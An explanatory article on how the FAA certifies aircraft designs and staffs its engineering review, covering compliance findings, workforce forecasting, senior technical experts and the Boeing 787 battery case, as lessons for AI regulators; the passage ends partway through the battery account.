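# How aircraft certification agencies staff expert engineering review, and what AI regulators could learn from them

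## How an aircraft design is approved

Aircraft certification is the process by which a public agency decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this. Its Aircraft Certification Service approves aircraft designs and oversees their manufacture, while its Flight Standards Service oversees airlines, pilots and maintenance. Civil aircraft need a certificate to operate legally in the country. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) traces this requirement to an act of 1926.

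The company that designs an airliner spends years on it and understands it better than any official can, but also wants to sell it. The agency can't establish that the aircraft is safe through test flights alone. According to the National Research Council, a key goal of the standards is that a safety-critical system should fail no more than once in a billion flight hours, and one aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires at least 150 hours of reliability flights for a new airliner, or 300 if its turbine engines are of a type new to certified aircraft. The company has to produce the rest of the evidence through analysis, other tests and records.

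American law makes the company mainly responsible for ensuring that an aircraft conforms to the rules. In 1984 the Supreme Court barred negligence claims against the FAA over two of its approvals. In passages that the National Research Council reprints, the court reasoned that manufacturers and operators must ensure conformity, while the FAA polices them through a "spot-check" program. The FAA's own duty was "to promote safety in air transportation, not to ensure it". The court left the FAA to decide how closely to police companies, and accepted that staffing and funding would affect that decision.

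### Showing and finding

In certification, the applicant (the company seeking approval of a design) *shows* compliance, and the FAA *finds* it. To show compliance, the applicant must demonstrate that the design meets every applicable requirement, explain to the FAA how it demonstrated this, and certify in a signed statement that it has complied. A federal statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, also requires an applicant who submits design data for a finding to certify that the data demonstrates compliance.

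A compliance finding is the formal judgement, by the agency or its delegate, that the applicant's evidence meets a given requirement. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the agency's standing instructions to its staff, describes a good compliance report as an ordered case that leads from the requirement to the claim, with enough evidence to convince the FAA of the claim's "overwhelming likelihood". Staff may choose not to review some of what the applicant submits, although they may examine any of it at any time. A finding therefore does not mean that a federal engineer repeated the work, and company employees authorised by the FAA make many of the findings.

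Under the eCFR, the aircraft must comply with the written rules, and the FAA must also find that no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe for its category. The FAA can therefore refuse a design because of a danger the rule-writers did not foresee. But an applicant that has met these conditions is entitled to the certificate, so the FAA cannot withhold approval over a general unease that it cannot tie to a requirement or an unsafe feature.

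### Agreeing the rules and the plan

Before applying, the company briefs the FAA on its design and points out anything novel. It then applies on an FAA form, with a drawing of the aircraft from three sides, basic data and a first version of its certification plan. The FAA names a project manager and assembles a team of engineers, test pilots and inspectors. For a new aircraft, it also sets up a board of managers to resolve disputes and decide when the project may move on.

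The team's first large task is to set the certification basis, the list of every rule the design must meet and the edition of each. Normally these are the rules in force on the day of application. An application for an airliner expires after five years unless the FAA has agreed to a longer period, and an applicant who misses the deadline must accept a later date and the rules in force then. The company therefore has a fixed set of rules to design to, but only for a limited time. The FAA can adjust the list by writing a special condition for a novel feature, accepting a design that does not literally comply with a rule but compensates with equivalent safety, or granting an exemption after public comment. Once both sides have agreed on the list, the FAA does not impose new policy unless it needs to address an unsafe feature that it has already ordered other manufacturers to correct.

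An ordinary entry on an airliner's list requires the windshield panes directly in front of the pilots, and the structure that holds them, to withstand the impact of a four-pound bird without penetration. According to LegalFix's *Windshields and windows*, the aircraft's speed relative to the bird is its design cruising speed (V<sub>C</sub>) at sea level. The FAA's *Bird Strike Airworthiness Standards*, a chart of such rules, gives the same bird weight. The requirement specifies the bird's weight, the speed and the result, but leaves the pane's material and thickness to the designer. This is the usual approach. The National Research Council found that regulations avoid dictating details as far as possible, provided that designers accept the burden of showing that their solution works.

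The applicant explains in the certification plan how it will show that the design meets each rule, whether by ground test, flight test, analysis or similarity to something already approved. It also lists the test articles, the schedule and the authorised people it plans to use. For the windshield, it might propose firing a bird carcass at a sample pane mounted in its real frame. The FAA publishes advisory circulars on methods it will accept, and applicants may propose others. The FAA's *Windows and Windshields* (2003), for instance, describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that windows can bear the loads of a pressurised cabin.

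The FAA team should approve test plans or witness tests only once it is satisfied that the company's plan, if carried out, would show compliance. The two sides agree on what will count as evidence before anyone has seen the results, so that neither can change the standard afterwards. Many projects combine the company's plan and the FAA's into one document that both sign. The team must not promise a certification date in it, because that would amount to changing the conditions for a certificate. The guide that the FAA and industry use for these joint plans describes a transition to "progressively less direct involvement" by the agency in the company's compliance work.

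### Testing the windshield

The applicant writes the test plan, and an FAA engineer approves it. The plan describes the pane, the equipment, and how technicians will calibrate the instruments. It also cites the rule at issue and gives a step-by-step procedure with pass/fail criteria.

Before the test, the applicant and the FAA check that the test pane matches the drawings, because a test on a thicker pane would not show how the production pane performs. The applicant inspects the whole test article and signs a statement that it conforms to the design. The FAA engineer then asks an FAA manufacturing inspector to check it against the drawings, specifications and manufacturing processes. The engineer can attach special instructions, such as a request for a pane at the thin end of the permitted range. Once the applicant has shown that the article conforms, nobody may alter it before the test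 unless the FAA agrees.

The applicant's staff run the test while a person authorised by the FAA watches. The witness may be the engineer who approved the plan, a colleague, an inspector or a designee (a private person authorised to make certain findings for the FAA). The witness checks that the staff follow the approved procedure and that the instruments seem to be giving valid data, then signs a record of the results. The applicant must also write its own test report and explain how the results satisfy the rule. The FAA engineer, or a designee if the agency has delegated the finding, reviews the report and explanation and makes the compliance finding. If the bird goes through, the FAA notifies the applicant in writing, citing the rule, and the applicant must fix the problem before it can get its certificate.

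An applicant can use calculation to comply with part of the same rule. The aircraft must have a means of protecting the pilots from flying windshield fragments unless the applicant shows, by analysis or tests, that dangerous fragmentation is improbable. When the applicant relies on analysis, the FAA approves the data, not the technique. It keeps no list of approved computer codes or formulas, and an applicant who uses a well-established method must still show that the result is valid for the particular windshield pane.

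For flight tests, the company flies first and reports the results. The FAA then decides which tests its own pilots will repeat to validate the whole package, though the two sides fly some tests together. After all the findings have been made, the board holds a final meeting and the FAA issues the type certificate, which approves the aircraft design. The certificate includes the drawings and specifications, the operating limitations, the rules that the design met and a public data sheet.

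### From one design to a fleet

A type certificate covers an aircraft's design but not the factory, for which the manufacturer needs a production certificate. The FAA grants one after reviewing how the company makes sure that each aircraft matches the approved design. Under the eCFR, the company must name an accountable manager, describe its quality system in a manual that the FAA approves, control its suppliers, audit itself and flight-test each aircraft. The windshields that customers receive do not go through the bird test, so its result applies to them only if the manufacturer ensures, through this system, that they are the same as the one that passed.

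Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it was built to the approved design and is safe to fly. If the manufacturer holds a production certificate, it can obtain this "without further showing", because the FAA has already examined the design and the factory closely, although the FAA may still inspect the aircraft first. Without a production certificate, the manufacturer must supply a statement of conformity for the aircraft, and the FAA must inspect it.

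Oversight of a design continues after the aircraft enters service. The holder of a type certificate must report any failure on a specified list within 24 hours of determining that it has occurred. The list includes engine failures, certain fires and flight-control defects that interfere with normal control. If the FAA concludes that a design is unsafe, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct the fault in aircraft already flying. It can also reopen the original approval in a special certification review. It can even suspend or revoke the type certificate, and doing so may ground every aircraft built under it.

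Windshields have also needed attention at this stage. In February 2025 the FAA published a directive on Boeing 787 flight-deck windows that might not withstand bird strikes, according to PolicyRisk's *Boeing 787s Swap Cockpit Windows to Survive Bird Strike Mayhem* (2025). Operators must replace any affected window found by inspection, at an estimated $105,420 each. An airliner can pass all the earlier stages and still carry passengers with a window that may not meet a basic requirement. When the National Research Council studied the Aircraft Certification Service in 1998, the service ranked the safety of aircraft already flying as its first priority, followed by rule-making and then new certificates.

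### Changed designs

Manufacturers often modify an existing airliner instead of designing a new one. A company that holds a type certificate can apply for an amended type certificate, which approves a change to the design. Anyone else who wants to make a major change applies for a supplemental type certificate. The applicant must show that the change, and the areas it affects, comply with the rules. It does not have to show compliance again for the rest of the aircraft. The company must seek a new type certificate only if the FAA finds the change so extensive that it calls for "a substantially complete investigation".

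Which edition of the rules applies is more contentious. The default is the edition in force when the company applies for the change. But under the eCFR, if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the applicant may use an earlier edition, going back as far as the rules in the existing certificate. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Even then, older rules can apply to areas that the change does not affect, and to areas where complying with the newer rule would be impractical or add little to safety.

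If a manufacturer lengthens the cabin but doesn't change the nose or the cruising speed, the windshield is unaffected and the earlier finding of compliance stands. If the new version also cruises ten per cent faster, a bird would hit the windshield with about 21 per cent more energy, so the company has to show compliance again even though it hasn't changed the glass. The old test data are still valid, but they may not show that the windshield can withstand the faster impact.

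The arrangement avoids repeating settled work and lets engineers concentrate on what is new. Its weakness is that someone must first correctly identify which parts of the design a change affects, and the applicant, who knows most about this, also gains most from keeping the list short. A series of modest changes can also add up to quite a different aircraft, so the FAA must judge each change together with all the relevant earlier ones. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX under this arrangement.

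### The corresponding terms in AI

Officials who review artificial intelligence also have to judge products that the makers know better than the officials do. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find security flaws in software or whether it misleads its users. An AI regulator, in the broad sense, is a public body that examines frontier models. Some of these bodies can legally demand information, impose fines or hold back a release, while others are government institutes that test models and give advice but cannot compel a developer to act.

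## The engineers and inspectors who do the review

The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service had a little over 1,400 employees in 2026, about half of them engineers. The Supreme Court recognised in 1984 that staffing affects how closely the FAA polices manufacturers. The number of engineers and their expertise therefore help determine how much of a new airliner the agency examines itself.

The Service is part of the FAA's much larger Aviation Safety organisation, and the figures for the two are easy to confuse. Aviation Safety employed 7,477 people on 10 January 2026, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*, an annual document for Congress that covers fiscal years 2026 to 2035. Most of these people oversee airlines, pilots and mechanics, or check that pilots are medically fit. In a vacancy notice of May 2026, the FAA said the Aircraft Certification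 Service had a staff of "over 1,400", less than a fifth of Aviation Safety's workforce, and a budget of about $350 million. In a similar notice in 2024, the FAA gave figures of about 1,500 people and $351 million, so the Service seems to have shrunk slightly on about the same budget, although both headcounts are rounded.

### The five divisions

The FAA's organisation chart of 4 October 2026 shows that the Service has five divisions and a few small offices, including one for senior technical experts. The FAA advertised for directors of three of the divisions in May 2026. *Director, Compliance and Airworthiness Division Job* (2026) and the notices for System Oversight and Integrated Certificate Management each describe the size of its division.

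| Division | Main work | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification Standards | Writes design rules and guidance | – | – |
| Compliance and Airworthiness | Applies the rules to designs and issues approvals | over 600 | $115 million |
| Integrated Certificate Management | Reviews and oversees the largest airliner programmes | about 250 | $66 million |
| System Oversight | Oversees companies and designees | over 300 | $50 million |
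| Mission Support | Runs training, information technology and budgets | – | – |

By subtraction, about 250 people are left for Certification Standards, Mission Support and the small offices together.

This structure mostly separates the people who write a rule from those who judge a particular design against it. The standards division, which the FAA called the Policy and Standards Division in an August 2026 notice, develops regulations and policy and works with industry standards bodies. It has separate branches for airliners and for smaller aircraft. But the FAA also expects engineers who review designs to represent their branches when it develops rules in their discipline.

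Most applicants deal with Compliance and Airworthiness. It has regional certification branches for the east, centre and west of the country, each with sections for airframes, mechanical systems, engines and propulsion, and avionics and electrical systems. A national branch supplies staff for flight test and human factors (the study of how people, here mainly pilots, use equipment and make mistakes with it). Other branches handle foreign designs, military projects and problems in aircraft already flying.

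System Oversight looks at companies rather than individual designs. It has offices near manufacturers in cities from Seattle to Orlando, and a branch that supervises designees. Its staff check whether companies have working systems for finding and correcting their own mistakes. The FAA reasons that strong oversight of this kind lets it concentrate its engineers on riskier and more novel designs.

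The FAA division for the largest aircraft, Integrated Certificate Management, has its own engineers in each discipline, a branch that oversees delegated work, and sections of inspectors for the factories at Everett, Renton and Charleston, where Boeing assembles its airliners. The inspectors who see a problem on the production line therefore work in the same division as the engineers who review the design. The Everett section's manager position was vacant in October 2026.

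Acting officials held 13 of the 16 senior posts on the front page of the chart, including those of executive director and deputy executive director. The other three were held by permanent division directors, whose posts the FAA had advertised in May. It had also advertised a deputy executive director's post that month, but the deputy on the October chart was still acting. Among branch managers, four of the five in System Oversight were acting, compared with one of the six in Integrated Certificate Management. Acting managers are badly placed to make commitments that take years, such as building up a scarce skill, though they may know the work well and nothing in the chart links their appointments to poor reviews.

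In January 2026 the FAA's Administrator announced an agency-wide reorganisation, which included a new office to run a single safety management system (a formal method for identifying and controlling risks). Five parts of the agency had previously done this work. About 200 posts were to move to the new office from Aviation Safety, none of them held by inspectors or engineers. Because the change was so recent, the FAA left any effects of it out of its workforce plan and warned that the plan's counts might need small adjustments.

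### What the engineers do and what they must know

An aviation safety engineer judges whether designs meet the rules. The FAA groups these engineers by discipline, mainly airframes, systems and equipment, propulsion, and flight test. An airframe engineer would normally review a windshield's bird-strike test, while a specialist in electrical systems would review the heating that keeps the windshield clear of ice.

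Reviewing test plans and reports is only part of the job. In a job notice for an airframe engineer, the FAA lists planning and carrying out certification projects, overseeing companies' compliance systems, and helping to resolve safety problems in aircraft already in service. The engineer must also brief manufacturers and foreign authorities, coach less experienced colleagues, and may lead a team. These duties take time that might otherwise go into reviewing designs.

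Applicants need an engineering degree or an accepted equivalent, such as a professional engineer's licence or a degree in a related subject like physics or computer science plus a year of supervised engineering work. Applicants for pay band J, where engineers work with little supervision, also need a year of specialised experience at the level just below. For the airframe post, this meant experience in certification or in evaluating the safety of aircraft structures.

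Some posts are much narrower. In the summer of 2026 the FAA advertised for an engineer who specialised in aircraft icing, and asked for experience with wind-tunnel and flight tests of ice build-up on aircraft surfaces. The engineer would check computer simulations of icing against such tests, improve the standards for ice protection, and solve all but unique technical problems without help. An expert in engine fatigue could not simply take over this work. The FAA could therefore have enough engineers in total but too few in one discipline, and a single headcount would not show the shortage.

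New technology widens the range of skills the FAA needs. Its 2026 plan lists software assurance, automation, cybersecurity, data analytics, machine learning and electric propulsion. The agency still needs people who understand older designs, because it remains responsible for the aircraft already flying.

FAA policy limits employees' investments in aviation companies and their outside work, and some employees must file financial disclosures. These rules give FAA employees a formal independence that a company's own engineers cannot have.

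### Factory inspectors

Aviation safety inspectors far outnumber engineers, but few of them work on certification. At the end of fiscal 2025, 251 non-supervisory inspectors worked on manufacturing, where they check test articles as well as factories, and only 57 of them covered large airliners. The other main groups were 1,616 inspectors for general aviation (roughly, private and other non-airline flying) and 980 for airlines.

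In January 2024, a panel known as a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The FAA responded by increasing its inspector staffing so that more inspectors could be present at production sites, according to its *Aviation Safety Workforce Plan* for fiscal 2025. The number assigned to airliner factories rose from 49 to 57, which is a large proportional increase, but the total is still small for factories that work on many aircraft at once.

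### Pay, training and age

Base pay for FAA aerospace engineers runs from $52,998 at the bottom of band G to $172,257 at the top of band K, according to the FAA's *Public Notice for Aerospace Engineer (Direct Hire)* (2025). The FAA adds a supplement that varies by location. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Program Compliance Specialist Job* (2026), for a non-engineering post in the same Service, lists a range of $95,489 to $148,037 for band J. In March 2026 the FAA offered $112,283 to $173,980 for an engineer to act as a division's technical adviser. In May it advertised a post for an inspector to oversee helicopter operators, at $105,932 to $137,714.

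The FAA competes with manufacturers and other agencies for these people. Its 2026 plan describes relocation payments of $10,000 and recruitment payments of $25,000, but only for inspectors in certain hard-to-fill posts. The agency was still considering whether to offer incentives for other skills in high demand. It has little room to fund them by cutting other costs, since pay and benefits made up 83.2 per cent of Aviation Safety's spending in fiscal 2025.

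New FAA engineers and inspectors receive between one and 15 weeks of initial technical training, depending on their specialty. Their supervisors then decide each year what further training they need. Inspectors, flight-test pilots and the staff who supervise designees must also take regular refresher courses. Fifteen weeks is enough to teach an experienced engineer how the FAA works but too short to make a graduate an expert on aircraft structures, so the agency relies on people who have already learned their profession.

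The ages of the staff reflect this. The average recruit to Aviation Safety is 46, up from 43 in the previous year's plan, and the average employee is 54. Over the last two fiscal years, staff in safety-critical jobs retired at an average age of 66. These averages cover the whole organisation, and those for engineers may differ. If they are similar, a typical recruit can serve for about 20 years, and the FAA must keep finding mid-career people willing to leave other jobs.

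### Hiring and losses

The FAA hired 104 engineers in fiscal 2024 and planned to hire 125 in fiscal 2025, but it hired only 60 that year. It lost 91, as Ryan reported in *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*, an article for the aviation news site AVweb, so it ended the year with 31 fewer engineers. The number of inspectors also fell, with 338 hired and 424 lost.

Yet the FAA wrote in its 2026 plan that Aviation Safety had "expanded its safety and engineering workforce", including more resources for certification engineering and new expertise in industrial and systems engineering. This may be true of those specialties, or over a longer period, but the total number of engineers did not grow in fiscal 2025.

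The losses are hard to explain from what the agency has published. More than 1,200 FAA employees left in 2025 under a federal programme to cut labour costs, according to AVweb's *FAA Faces Staffing Crisis Amid Wave Of Departures*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. The FAA said engineers and inspectors were not part of the programme, but some inspectors were considering resigning over orders to return to the office, possible pension changes and political pressure. People inside the agency were also concerned that losing experienced staff could slow the issuing of airworthiness directives.

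The FAA planned to hire 90 engineers in fiscal 2026, which it presented as a 50 per cent increase. The percentage is correct, but only because the FAA hired fewer than half the engineers it had planned to in 2025. It hired more than 90 in 2024.

Under the plan, according to Ryan, the number of engineers would rise by about 11 per cent, from 728 in fiscal 2025 to 810 in fiscal 2035. The number of inspectors would rise by about 20 per cent, from 4,086 to 4,888. The FAA expects to hire an average of 75 engineers a year and lose 66, for a net gain of nine. If it hired 75 a year but kept losing 91, as it did in 2025, it would have about 568 engineers in 2035.

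That is only an illustration, since one bad year may not repeat itself. But the FAA lowered its forecast after losing 91 engineers in 2025. In the previous year's plan, it had expected to lose an average of 69 a year. It cut that estimate to 66, on the ground that losses would stay at historical levels.

### How the FAA calculates the number it needs

The workforce plan also estimates how many engineers and inspectors the work requires. Analysts sort the work into types of activity and use timekeeping records to find the average hours staff spend on each one. The FAA calls this average the *nominal time* and recalculates it every year. The analysts then forecast how many times staff will perform each activity in each of the next ten years, based on expected industry growth and what local offices know about upcoming work.

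Multiplying the two figures gives the total hours of work. To turn hours into people, one must divide by the hours that each person has available:

**engineers needed = (average hours per activity × number of activities) ÷ available hours per engineer**

Staff are available for fewer hours than they are paid for, because they take leave, travel, attend training and do administrative work. The FAA records and projects the time spent on all of these.

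A hypothetical office expects 400 design reviews next year. Its past reviews averaged 60 hours each, and each engineer has 1,500 hours a year for this work. At that average, the reviews will take 24,000 hours, so the office needs 16 engineers. But if a sound review takes 90 hours, with time for the engineer to question the assumptions and follow up on odd results, the reviews will take 36,000 hours and the office needs 24 engineers.

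The office cannot tell from its records which figure is right. If it has had only 16 engineers for years, they have had 24,000 hours a year to share among 400 reviews, and they finished on time by checking only as much as they could in 60 hours each. Next year the analysts will enter 60 hours into the formula and conclude that the office needs the 16 engineers it already has.

The estimate can also fall when staffing falls. If two engineers leave and the other 14 still complete all 400 reviews, the average falls to 52.5 hours per review. Once that average enters the records, the formula gives a requirement of 14 engineers, so it no longer shows a need to replace the two who left.

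Growth in the industry doesn't correct the error. If the number of reviews rises by ten per cent, the staff given by the formula rises from 16 engineers to 17.6, but the staff needed for sound reviews rises from 24 to 26.4, so the shortfall grows from 8 to 8.8.

Refusing to hurry does not necessarily help either. If each review takes 90 hours, 16 engineers can complete about 267 a year, and the remaining 133 must wait. The nominal time is now right, but if the analysts base their forecast only on completed reviews, not those waiting, they will again forecast a need for 16 engineers.

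The FAA has partly recognised the problem. It says its model estimates the staff required for "the same level of effort" as current activities. Its analysts also try to identify how activities would change with more or fewer staff, and specialists can adjust the results. These steps could correct for past shortages, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do because the FAA does not publish the size of the corrections.

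Specialists' judgement matters most for new kinds of work, because there are no past hours to average. The FAA adjusts its results for growing fields such as drones, and for automation that may save staff time. In July 2025 the FAA published a rule that widened the range of permitted light-sport aircraft, and it expects this to increase demand for both engineers and inspectors.

The forecasts for airliner factories show how little the FAA's staffing projections can change. In its 2025 plan, the FAA projected 53 inspectors at these factories in fiscal 2026. By the end of fiscal 2025 it already had 57, having sent more after the door-plug accident. Its next plan again projected 53 for 2026, and 53 for 2027. It would be odd if the accident had not changed the number of inspectors needed at all, though the difference is only four people and there may be a good reason for it.

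Past hours can also overstate how many staff an agency needs. If engineers spend 20 hours of every review on duplicate paperwork, the formula will include those hours in the staffing requirement. The agency must also decide what a sound review consists of and estimate how long that takes, for instance by having experienced engineers repeat a sample of past reviews without a deadline. The FAA wrote in both plans that it was working on a way to test how its results change when the assumptions do. In the invented example, changing only the assumed hours for a sound review raises the requirement by half.

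An understaffed office can also leave more findings to designees and company employees. At the end of 2025 the Aircraft Certification Service had 1,889 individual designees and 63 authorised companies. When an office delegates more, its engineers record fewer hours reviewing designs and more supervising the people who review them. The FAA includes this supervision in its model, so a shortage that increases delegation can later appear in the forecasts as a reduced need for engineers to review designs themselves.

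## Senior experts and technology the rules do not cover

An FAA engineer who reviews electrical systems may have to judge generators, wiring and batteries on several projects, while an engineer at a battery supplier may have spent a career on one kind of cell. This difference in expertise matters less when a rule is old and both sides know which tests work. With new technology, the FAA may have to write the requirement and then decide what evidence would satisfy it. The agency therefore keeps a small group of senior technical experts for its review engineers to consult, each with a national or international reputation in one discipline.

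### The 1980 report

The idea of such a tier dates from 1979, when an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine and crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. The Secretary of Transportation set up a committee to examine how the FAA certified aircraft. Its 13 members worked for six months under George Low, a former deputy head of NASA, according to Time's *A blue-ribbon panel finds air-safety agency short on skills*.

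*Type Certification and Rule Making*, a chapter of the committee's 1980 National Research Council report, found that industry engineers were more competent and up to date than the FAA's. The committee accepted that this was unavoidable for design details. It was more worried about the FAA's senior staff, who it thought did too little to question the basic concepts behind a design.

The FAA had 318 aerospace engineers and 50 test pilots, and assigned 20 to 30 people to a new airliner, most of whom also had other duties. Boeing, by contrast, expected to have about 4,000 engineers working on its 767 at the peak. Lockheed estimated that it would submit about 300,000 drawings and changes and 2,000 engineering reports to certify one wide-body aircraft. In most cases FAA staff gave this material "only a cursory review", and concentrated on details at the expense of the overall design. The committee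 concluded that a type certificate showed compliance with "the letter, but not necessarily the spirit" of the rules.

Many senior posts were also empty. The FAA's Western office, which dealt with Douglas and Lockheed, had gone nearly a year without a regional director, a deputy director or a chief engineer, who would have chaired its certification board. The committee blamed, among other things, the cost of living in Los Angeles and personnel rules that blocked promotion for specialists who did not manage people. Engineers also told the committee they feared their superiors would not support them if they went beyond the letter of a regulation.

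In October 1979, while the committee was at work, the FAA's Administrator announced plans to recruit "national resource specialists" in fields such as advanced materials and aeroelasticity (how a structure bends and vibrates in an airflow). The committee wanted to go much further and proposed a central engineering organisation that would start with 20 to 30 specialists and grow over five to seven years to include half to three-quarters of the FAA's engineers and test pilots. Its members would have made the key government decisions on new designs, in reviews at important stages of the work. The FAA recruited some specialists but used them as advisers to the existing staff.

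### Unfilled posts in 1993

Thirteen years later the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at the same problem. In *Aircraft Certification*, the GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, Mead (1993) said the FAA had identified a need for 23 specialists but authorised only 11 posts and filled eight. The FAA said it couldn't attract qualified people. Some of the eight were also covering subjects the agency had intended for specialists it never hired.

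Review engineers did not have to consult the specialists, and the specialists did not have to get involved in projects. One specialist learned from an industry contact that Boeing's proposed design for the 777 left out "crack stoppers", devices on the fuselage skin that keep cracks from growing to a dangerous size. The specialist intervened, and said that Boeing was reviewing its test procedures as a result. The FAA engineer on the project had not asked for help because she saw no problem. This is a serious weakness in any system that relies on people to ask for advice, because an engineer may not know enough about a new technology to recognise that she needs help.

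An internal FAA study cited by Mead found that the agency's engineers had not understood the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, which handles navigation and monitors other systems. They left approval of the entire system to Boeing employees acting for the FAA. They also knew little about ten other systems, including the brakes, and handed over key analyses that the FAA had kept for itself on earlier projects. Of the 12 engineers in Seattle and Los Angeles who approved aircraft software, only one had attended a software course in the previous three fiscal years.

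GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993) reported that FAA staff no longer approved test plans or analyses of hypothetical failures. The 1980 committee had listed both among the decisions the FAA reserved for its own staff, and considered this a safeguard against conflicts of interest.

Whether any of this had made aircraft more dangerous is less clear. Investigators had identified the cause of 122 accidents between 1983 and 1992 in which an airliner was damaged beyond economic repair. They attributed 84 to flight crews and only 16 to the aircraft's design, systems or structure. Mead credited the manufacturers' skill and commitment for the good record, and questioned how much the FAA had added to it. The testimony's main counterexample was a Boeing 767 that crashed in Thailand in 1991, killing 223 people, after a thrust reverser (which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft on landing)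 deployed in flight. Thai investigators found that nobody had tested, in flight or in a wind tunnel, the designers' assumptions about what would happen if a reverser deployed at high speed.

The FAA responded slowly. In January 1995 it concluded in an assessment that it needed 18 specialists, five fewer than its earlier figure, and by July 1996 it had hired two more people, as the GAO recorded in its follow-up. In May 1996 it issued guidance on when to involve the specialists, such as at early project meetings.

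### What the experts can decide

The FAA now has two grades of senior technical expert. The higher is the Chief Scientist and Technical Advisor, and the lower is the Senior Technical Specialist. Order 8000.80A, the FAA's *Aviation Safety (AVS) Chief Scientific and Technical Advisor (CSTA)* (2010), sets out how the agency chooses and uses them.

Service directors recommend how many posts to have, within their budgets, and choose the disciplines after periodic studies of industry trends. The FAA advertises each vacancy nationally. It expects a Chief Scientist to have a graduate degree or equivalent experience, to have done significant research, and to have written documents that are widely read in the field. Honours from major organisations and a reputation as a sought-after consultant also count. A Senior Technical Specialist can have a less distinguished academic record but must be able to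 devise new approaches and policies. Few people can meet these standards, which may help explain why the FAA had trouble filling the posts in the 1990s.

Chief Scientists choose which issues to pursue, within the FAA's priorities and resources, and decide which requests for help to take first. They lead research, help write standards, train FAA staff and represent the agency abroad. The FAA's *AVS Senior Technical Experts Program* says the experts also work on projects that no policy covers yet and help resolve technical disputes.

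They make recommendations on a design but do not have the final say. Under the order, the responsible office must document whether it accepts or rejects an expert's recommendation. The previous version, the FAA's *Regulation and Certification (AVR) Chief Scientific and Technical Advisor* (2002), described experts' recommendations as "authoritative and conclusive from the technical perspective". In 2010, the FAA dropped those words and began requiring a written answer.

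One can reasonably argue that the office should keep the decision, because it has to apply the rules consistently across a whole aircraft and an expert in one discipline may give too much weight to that discipline's risks. The written answer also makes it harder for a manager to ignore an expert quietly. But it helps only after an expert has made a recommendation, and the 2010 order provides only that officials "may contact" the experts for assistance.

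### Twenty-one posts

The FAA chart of October 2026 lists 14 Chief Scientists and seven Senior Technical Specialists, a total of 21 people in 18 disciplines. That is close to the bottom of the range the 1980 committee proposed as a starting point. There is about one expert for every 35 FAA engineers, although the experts also serve other parts of Aviation Safety.

| Grade | Disciplines |
|---|---|
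| Both grades | Composites, flight simulation, human factors |
| Chief Scientist only | Artificial intelligence and machine learning, crash dynamics, dynamic systems, electromagnetics, fatigue and damage, meteorological effects, propulsion, rotorcraft, safety and risk, satellite navigation, wake turbulence |
| Senior Technical Specialist only | Aviation fuels, cabin safety, data analytics, electric power systems |

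Only three disciplines have more than one expert. In each of the other 15, a single resignation would leave the FAA without anyone at this level until it found a replacement. One person covers all of artificial intelligence and machine learning, though the FAA expects to see more of both in aircraft. No post is named for conventional software, the subject that most troubled the GAO in 1993, but some of the experts may cover it under other titles.

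The tier has grown recently, even as the FAA lost engineers overall. In July 2025 the FAA's *Senior Technical Experts Program (STEP)* listed 18 people in 15 disciplines. The FAA has since added cabin safety, data analytics and electric power systems.

### Writing a rule for one design

When a company proposes a feature that regulators did not foresee, FAA engineers first check whether existing regulations cover it. If the regulations lack adequate safety standards because the feature is novel or unusual, the FAA writes a special condition, a safety requirement for that one design.

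The certification office works this out in an *issue paper*, which explains where the existing rules fall short, sets out the proposed special condition, and tracks technical and legal questions until the office and the applicant settle them. The applicant participates fully in the process. The FAA then publishes the proposed condition for public comment and adds the final version to the certification basis. A special condition is meant to match the level of safety in the existing regulations, so the FAA does not use one to hold new technology to a higher standard than old.

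The FAA and the applicant must next agree on how the applicant will show that it meets the condition. For a windshield, they can draw on long experience of which bird-strike tests are realistic. For a new technology there may be no such experience, and the people who know most about it usually work for the applicant or its suppliers. The FAA can use another issue paper to tell applicants which methods it will accept. On some projects it also convenes a technical advisory board, a panel of specialists that examines the work in addition to the ordinary team's review. The tests and compliance findings then proceed as they would for any other rule.

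A special condition can therefore be sound even when the agreed test is too weak to show that the design meets it, as happened with the Boeing 787's batteries.

### The Boeing 787's batteries

In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA's Seattle office that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787. The main battery would power selected electrical equipment, and a second battery of the same model would start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Each battery weighed about 62 pounds and held eight cells filled with a flammable liquid. Boeing and the FAA expected the 787 to be the first airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the power conversion system, and Thales hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to design and make the batteries.

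The FAA understood the general danger. In an issue paper of March 2006, it warned that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone than older types to internal failures that could cause *thermal runaway*, a self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure. Makers of phones and electric vehicles had already had safety problems with these batteries. The issue paper is quoted in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates accidents.

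In September 2007 the FAA issued nine special conditions. The second required the design to "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". The sixth required protection against the maximum heat that could come from a short circuit of the battery "or of its individual cells". Others covered toxic gases, corrosive leaks, charging, crew warnings and maintenance. The rule-writers had therefore foreseen both the short circuit and the thermal runaway that later occurred.

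#### The prediction

Boeing's safety assessment classified a battery releasing smoke and fire as catastrophic, with a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. It classified smoke or venting without fire as hazardous, with a limit of one in ten million. A cell vents when pressure inside it bursts a safety disc and gas escapes. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, so it focused on preventing that. It believed that a short circuit inside a cell would make the cell vent, but would not set it on fire or spread to neighbouring cells.

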